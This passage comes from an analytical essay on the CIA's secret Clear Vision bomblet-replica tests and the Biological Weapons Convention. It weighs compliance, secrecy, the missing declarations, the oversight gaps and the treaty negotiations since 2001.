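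That record includes evidence that Enemark does not use. The British draft of July 1969, which Leitenberg reprints, would have banned equipment "the purpose of which is to facilitate" the hostile use of germs. The final text has "designed to use" instead. The negotiators may have wanted to change the test from purpose to design, or may only have been tidying the language. The draft also allowed a peaceful justification for germs but not for equipment, so the difference between the two clauses was there from the start. Hoinkes's conclusion about breakout would be useful evidence too, but Ruppe did not quote the documents she had read.

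Later practice does little to clarify what the treaty means. American officials have repeatedly argued that compliance should be judged by intent. Ruppe reports that John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said in a 2002 speech that the test should be a country's intent, not its equipment. But the American position does not show that the treaty's other members agree.

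No BWC body has ruled on the question, and the treaty did not create a court that could. At an Arms Control Association press conference in November 2001, Leonard explained that members may ask one another for clarification or appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Consultation does not guarantee an answer either. When members met formally in 2022 to consider Russian accusations against the United States and Ukraine, they could not agree on whether the accusations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022).

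## Whether the tests were worth the secrecy and suspicion

Some of Clinton's aides had doubted that the benefits of the tests justified the risks. The White House lawyer found that the project was legal, but even a ruling in the CIA's favour would not have shown that the tests were a good idea.

### What the tests could add to American defences

The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet bomblets, but the agency did not know how much harm they could do. A sound estimate could have helped officials decide how hard to try to stop a sale, or how much medicine and protective equipment troops would need. The agency also seems to have had some standard for what it would copy. According to Miller and colleagues, it hesitated to reproduce the Russian anthrax strain because no specific report showed an adversary trying to turn it into a weapon.

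Rosenberg found it hard to see how the tests would affect the response to a bomblet attack, since that response "ought to assume the worst". A commander who learns that biological bomblets have fallen will order masks and treatment whether the bomblets spread germs well or badly. She preferred general measures such as detection, diagnosis and decontamination, which do not depend on how any one weapon performs.

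Her argument is persuasive about responding to an attack but less so about planning for one. Assuming the worst about every threat is expensive, and part of an intelligence agency's job is to find out which threats are less serious than they look. The tests could help with that only if somebody used the results. Bill Harlow, the CIA's spokesman, called the work "necessary", but neither he nor the officials who spoke anonymously named a vaccine, a detector or a military plan that changed because of it. The CIA has published no results, so outsiders cannot check whether the tests were useful.

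The replica may also have been an unreliable guide to the original. The CIA never obtained a Soviet bomblet, and the published account leaves out what the CIA's engineers worked from. They would have had to guess any details they lacked.

### How far Tucker's objections apply

Tucker argued more broadly against threat assessment in 2004, but he mainly objected to creating new germs to anticipate what an enemy might invent. He argued, for example, that officials assumed terrorists had advanced skills that they lacked. That objection hardly applies to Clear Vision, which dealt with a weapon that Soviet engineers had already designed and that a state reportedly wanted to buy.

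He also warned of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an adversary would approach a technical problem as the analyst would. This is a serious danger when scientists try to predict future inventions. When they copy an existing weapon, it matters only where they lack information about the original, though there may have been many gaps in what the CIA knew.

Tucker also worried about leaks and thought trusted insiders were the greatest risk, because they could carry a germ culture out of a laboratory in a small vial. The FBI later concluded that an army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The CIA tested its replica with simulants, so the project created no dangerous germ to steal, but an insider could still have passed on the design or the test results. If the bomblet was already for sale, its design was less of a secret, but measurements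 of its performance could have been valuable to a buyer.

Tucker's remaining objection fits Clear Vision closely. He described a "security dilemma", in which a state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. Governments cannot reliably judge intentions, so they react to one another's capabilities. A rival that learns of secret American work on a biological weapon may start similar work, and what begins as defence may turn into a weapons programme.

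In 1993 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service listed signs that a country is developing biological weapons, including secret research programmes, equipment for studying how biological aerosols behave, and the purchase of delivery systems. Leitenberg reprints the list. A Russian analyst who learned of Clear Vision could have found evidence of the first two signs and a failed attempt at the third. Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a senior official in the Soviet programme, warned the day after the *Times* article appeared that anyone who starts "modeling or mimicking actual weapons" enters "very sensitive areas", according to Rosenberg.

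But Tucker based his argument on how states generally behave and did not identify any government that had expanded its programme because of Clear Vision.

### The missing declaration

BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs), and in 1991 they extended the exchange to biodefence programmes. The commitment is political, not legal, so leaving something out does not break the treaty.

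The United States declared none of the three projects that the *Times* revealed. According to Leitenberg, its declarations covered only some of the work of the Defense Department and its contractors, and nothing from the CIA or the Department of Energy. He thought the government was relying on the wording of one form, on which countries give details of facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to the national biodefence programme. Battelle is a large contractor that does many other kinds of work, so a single CIA project there could easily have fallen below that threshold.

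The wording is a weak excuse for leaving out a whole agency. The 1991 form also calls for a summary of the principal research in the national programme, wherever it takes place. The government could argue that work on one bomblet was not "principal" research, but Leitenberg believed that the criteria required the government to report the projects.

Tucker thought the Bush administration's explanation made matters worse. It seemed to imply that the CBMs, and perhaps the treaty itself, applied only to the Defense Department. Leitenberg found a similar idea in the report of a November 2000 meeting between British and American military officials. The report stated that treaties including the BWC "do not apply" to the Departments of Justice and Energy. He rightly called this "ludicrous", since a treaty binds the whole state. But the meeting was about non-lethal weapons, and the passage he quotes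 does not mention the CIA. The agency's own lawyers evidently thought the treaty applied to the CIA, because they examined whether the replica complied with it.

### The arguments for secrecy and openness

Many national security officials under both Clinton and Bush believed that disclosure would give adversaries a "road map" to the country's most serious weaknesses. They made this argument against the draft protocol, but the same concern applies to a single project. An enemy might have learned from the Clear Vision test results whether the bomblet was worth buying. News of the CIA's search for a bomblet might also have exposed the people helping the agency.

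These are good reasons to protect results and sources, but they do not show that the CIA had to conceal the whole project. The Pentagon had made the same distinction in its 1989 environmental impact statement, which Rosenberg quotes. It said that all work in its biological defence programme was unclassified, although officials could classify results that revealed military weaknesses. It also listed the programme's facilities and contractors. Rosenberg points out that after the *Times* article the Pentagon declared that the country had lost no critical information.

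Leonard wanted scientists and the public to be able to examine such experiments. He told Miller and colleagues that openness was important evidence that the United States was acting with a "clean heart". He also argued that when a secret programme comes to light, other people ignore the fine distinctions that government lawyers have drawn and choose the harshest interpretation.

The Harvard Sussex Program's editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* took a similar view of biodefence work in general. It argued that governments would usually reassure other states by routinely declaring where such work took place and what kind it was. If the same facts leaked instead, they could strengthen officials elsewhere who wanted to start prohibited work.

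A declaration would have let other governments object to the replica while the project was still going on, and the legal dispute would have been public. That risk had nothing to do with military secrets. It may have been a reason for the CIA to avoid a declaration, but the agency could hardly have offered it to other members of the treaty.

### The rejection of the draft protocol

Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was "a significant reason" for rejecting the draft protocol in July 2001. The draft would have required members to disclose where they did defensive research involving gene-splicing or the germs most likely to be used as weapons. International inspectors could then have visited those sites, probably including Battelle's laboratory at West Jefferson.

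Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, had hinted at the problem two weeks before the rejection. According to Rosenberg, he admitted to a House subcommittee that several agencies had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures because their biological work raised "ambiguities" about its purpose. She also wrote that he reportedly came to agree with the rejection after seeing what Battelle was doing under Project Jefferson, the Pentagon programme that included the anthrax plan.

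If that report is right, Clear Vision was probably a minor factor. The CIA had already closed it, and a test with simulants did not clearly fall under the research the draft covered. The administration also had other objections, including that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger companies' trade secrets.

Two days after the *Times* article, Rosenberg and Leitenberg (2001) replied in *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?* that the draft contained "multiple safeguards" for confidential information. They argued that monitoring would not force the United States to reveal its particular strengths and weaknesses. Their short newspaper commentary did not explain how the safeguards worked, so it could not show that these would have satisfied officials who knew about the classified projects.

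The rejection also had a drawback for American intelligence. The Harvard Sussex editorial asked how the United States would now resolve its questions about the military biological facilities at Yekaterinburg, Kirov and Sergiyev Posad, which had done offensive work under the Soviet Union. The CIA had built a replica of a Soviet weapon because it could not obtain a real one. A protocol that Russia had joined might have given American officials a way to ask about the places that had worked on such weapons, though inspectors might not have learned much there.

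### Who should have decided

Former senior Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the secret projects were so poorly coordinated that even the White House did not know their full extent. Clinton had become intensely interested in germ weapons, yet nobody briefed him on the projects. Officials from both administrations worried that the government had no central system for vetting such proposals. One former senior White House official conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking that the projects were useful for defence and consistent with the country's arms control commitments.

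By that standard, Clear Vision received more attention than the other two projects. Leitenberg wrote that it was the only one of the three to reach the National Security Council, and that the council's official responsible for chemical and biological weapons did not know about the others. But the White House began its review only after the CIA had started work.

Congress may have known less than the CIA suggested. Tucker wrote that when agencies began secret threat assessment studies in the late 1990s, they did not inform Congress of the change in policy. Harlow said the CIA had briefed the appropriate oversight committees on its work. Both statements could be true if the agency told a few members about the project without explaining that it was part of a wider change in policy.

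Leitenberg wanted to keep intelligence agencies out of biodefence. He argued that the CIA could get any information it needed from the many other agencies doing this work, such as the army's medical laboratory. The CIA justified its role by its duty to protect the country, but he wrote that this duty did not entitle it to take over the work of the Coast Guard. He also cited the agency's history. In 1975 it emerged that the CIA had kept pathogens and toxins for its own use despite Nixon's order to destroy American stocks. Intelligence agencies had also run the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes in their early years. He argued that their involvement therefore arouses suspicion almost at once, and that the secrecy of their work is the least of the reasons.

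Other governments have reason to distrust the CIA because of its history, but that history does not show that another agency would have handled the replica better. The Pentagon never told the White House about its germ factory in Nevada, and it too left secret projects out of the American declarations. Finding out what a foreign weapon can do is also ordinary intelligence work, although the CIA could have asked an army laboratory to run the tests. Independent review before the work began would have addressed the problem more directly than moving the work to another secretive agency.

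### The double-standard charge and reactions abroad

Some of the sharpest critics had served in the government. Clinton administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had worked on a model germ bomb, a germ factory and a more potent anthrax at the same time. Tucker thought the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran, for example, of violating the BWC for the same work. Rosenberg and Leitenberg added that other countries would no doubt call their own work threat assessment too.

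In May 2002 John Bolton of the State Department accused Cuba of "at least a limited offensive" research effort but offered no evidence. Other officials told reporters that Cuba had been experimenting with anthrax. Leitenberg later asked what distinguished this work from American biodefence, which had also used anthrax for decades.

Defenders of the CIA can answer that a country's record matters. The United States had destroyed its arsenal and published much about its biodefence work, while the Soviet Union and Iraq had lied about large weapons programmes. But the CIA had kept Clear Vision secret, so outsiders could not credit the United States with openness about it. The charge is also stronger against the three American projects together than against Clear Vision alone, because a bomb, a factory and a new strain look more like a weapons programme than one unfinished bomblet does.

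Foreign governments said little in public. Leitenberg quotes a press report from October 2001 that European states had remained silent and that the European Union had not officially discussed the disclosures. One European official feared the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that questionable work was legitimate biodefence, and expected Western governments to raise the matter privately. At the treaty talks in Geneva, Germany and Australia briefly defended the American programme, and only Iran and China criticised it, both mildly.

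The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article and probably explain part of this restraint. According to Rosenberg, American allies, whom she did not name, said privately that they would have shown their consternation openly if sympathy for the United States had not overshadowed their anger. The public defence by Germany and Australia suggests that the allies were divided, or that they preferred not to argue in public.

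### Threat assessment and treaty talks since 2001

The American government continued threat assessment and made it a formal part of biodefence. In April 2004 President George W. Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), which divided biodefence work among federal agencies. According to Tucker, the directive required the Department of Homeland Security to assess new biological threats every two years. Its public summary also endorsed "Red Teaming", in which officials or scientists take the part of an enemy. Tucker noted that this could range from writing scenarios to testing new weapons techniques in a laboratory.

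Much of the laboratory work was planned for the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) in Maryland, whose plans had alarmed Leonard. Colonel Gerald Parker, a Homeland Security official, promised that its scientists would not make germs more harmful just to see what would happen. He said they might have to study an enhanced germ if validated information indicated that someone else had already made one. The CIA could have defended Clear Vision in much the same way, since the project was copying an existing weapon. Tucker doubted that such a rule would reassure other countries, which cannot see the intelligence behind each decision.

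The Department of Homeland Security later set up a Compliance Review Group of its own senior officials to check its biological projects against the BWC. The Defense Department also reviews its own programmes for compliance with arms control treaties. Under these arrangements, legal review comes earlier in a project than it did at the White House in the 1990s. But each department still judges its own work, and neither process would automatically cover a project run by the CIA.

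The international declarations remain weak. Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues report in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that, by December 2023, 47 BWC members had never submitted one and no established system existed for regularly assessing those that others submitted. Even if the United States had declared Clear Vision, no international body would have been responsible for examining the declaration.

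Verification had little support among BWC members for two decades after the protocol failed. Another essay in the same collection, by Yassif, Korol and Kane, traces its return to a 2021 speech by the American official Bonnie Jenkins, who proposed a group of experts to study compliance and transparency. Members created a working group the following year. Yassif, Korol and Kane doubt that full verification is technically possible, because even intrusive inspections may not reveal why a laboratory is studying a germ. A bomblet is easier to recognise, and inspectors who found the CIA's replica could have established what it was. Governments would still have disagreed about whether Article I(2) allowed it.

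The working group held its second-to-last session in August 2026, with declarations and verification on its agenda. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a proposed body to review new science, but deep disagreement about controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. The session produced only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A seventh revision of the group's draft recommendations followed on 27 August, leaving five days of negotiation in December to finish the text before a review conference in 2027. On 7 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*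 (2026).
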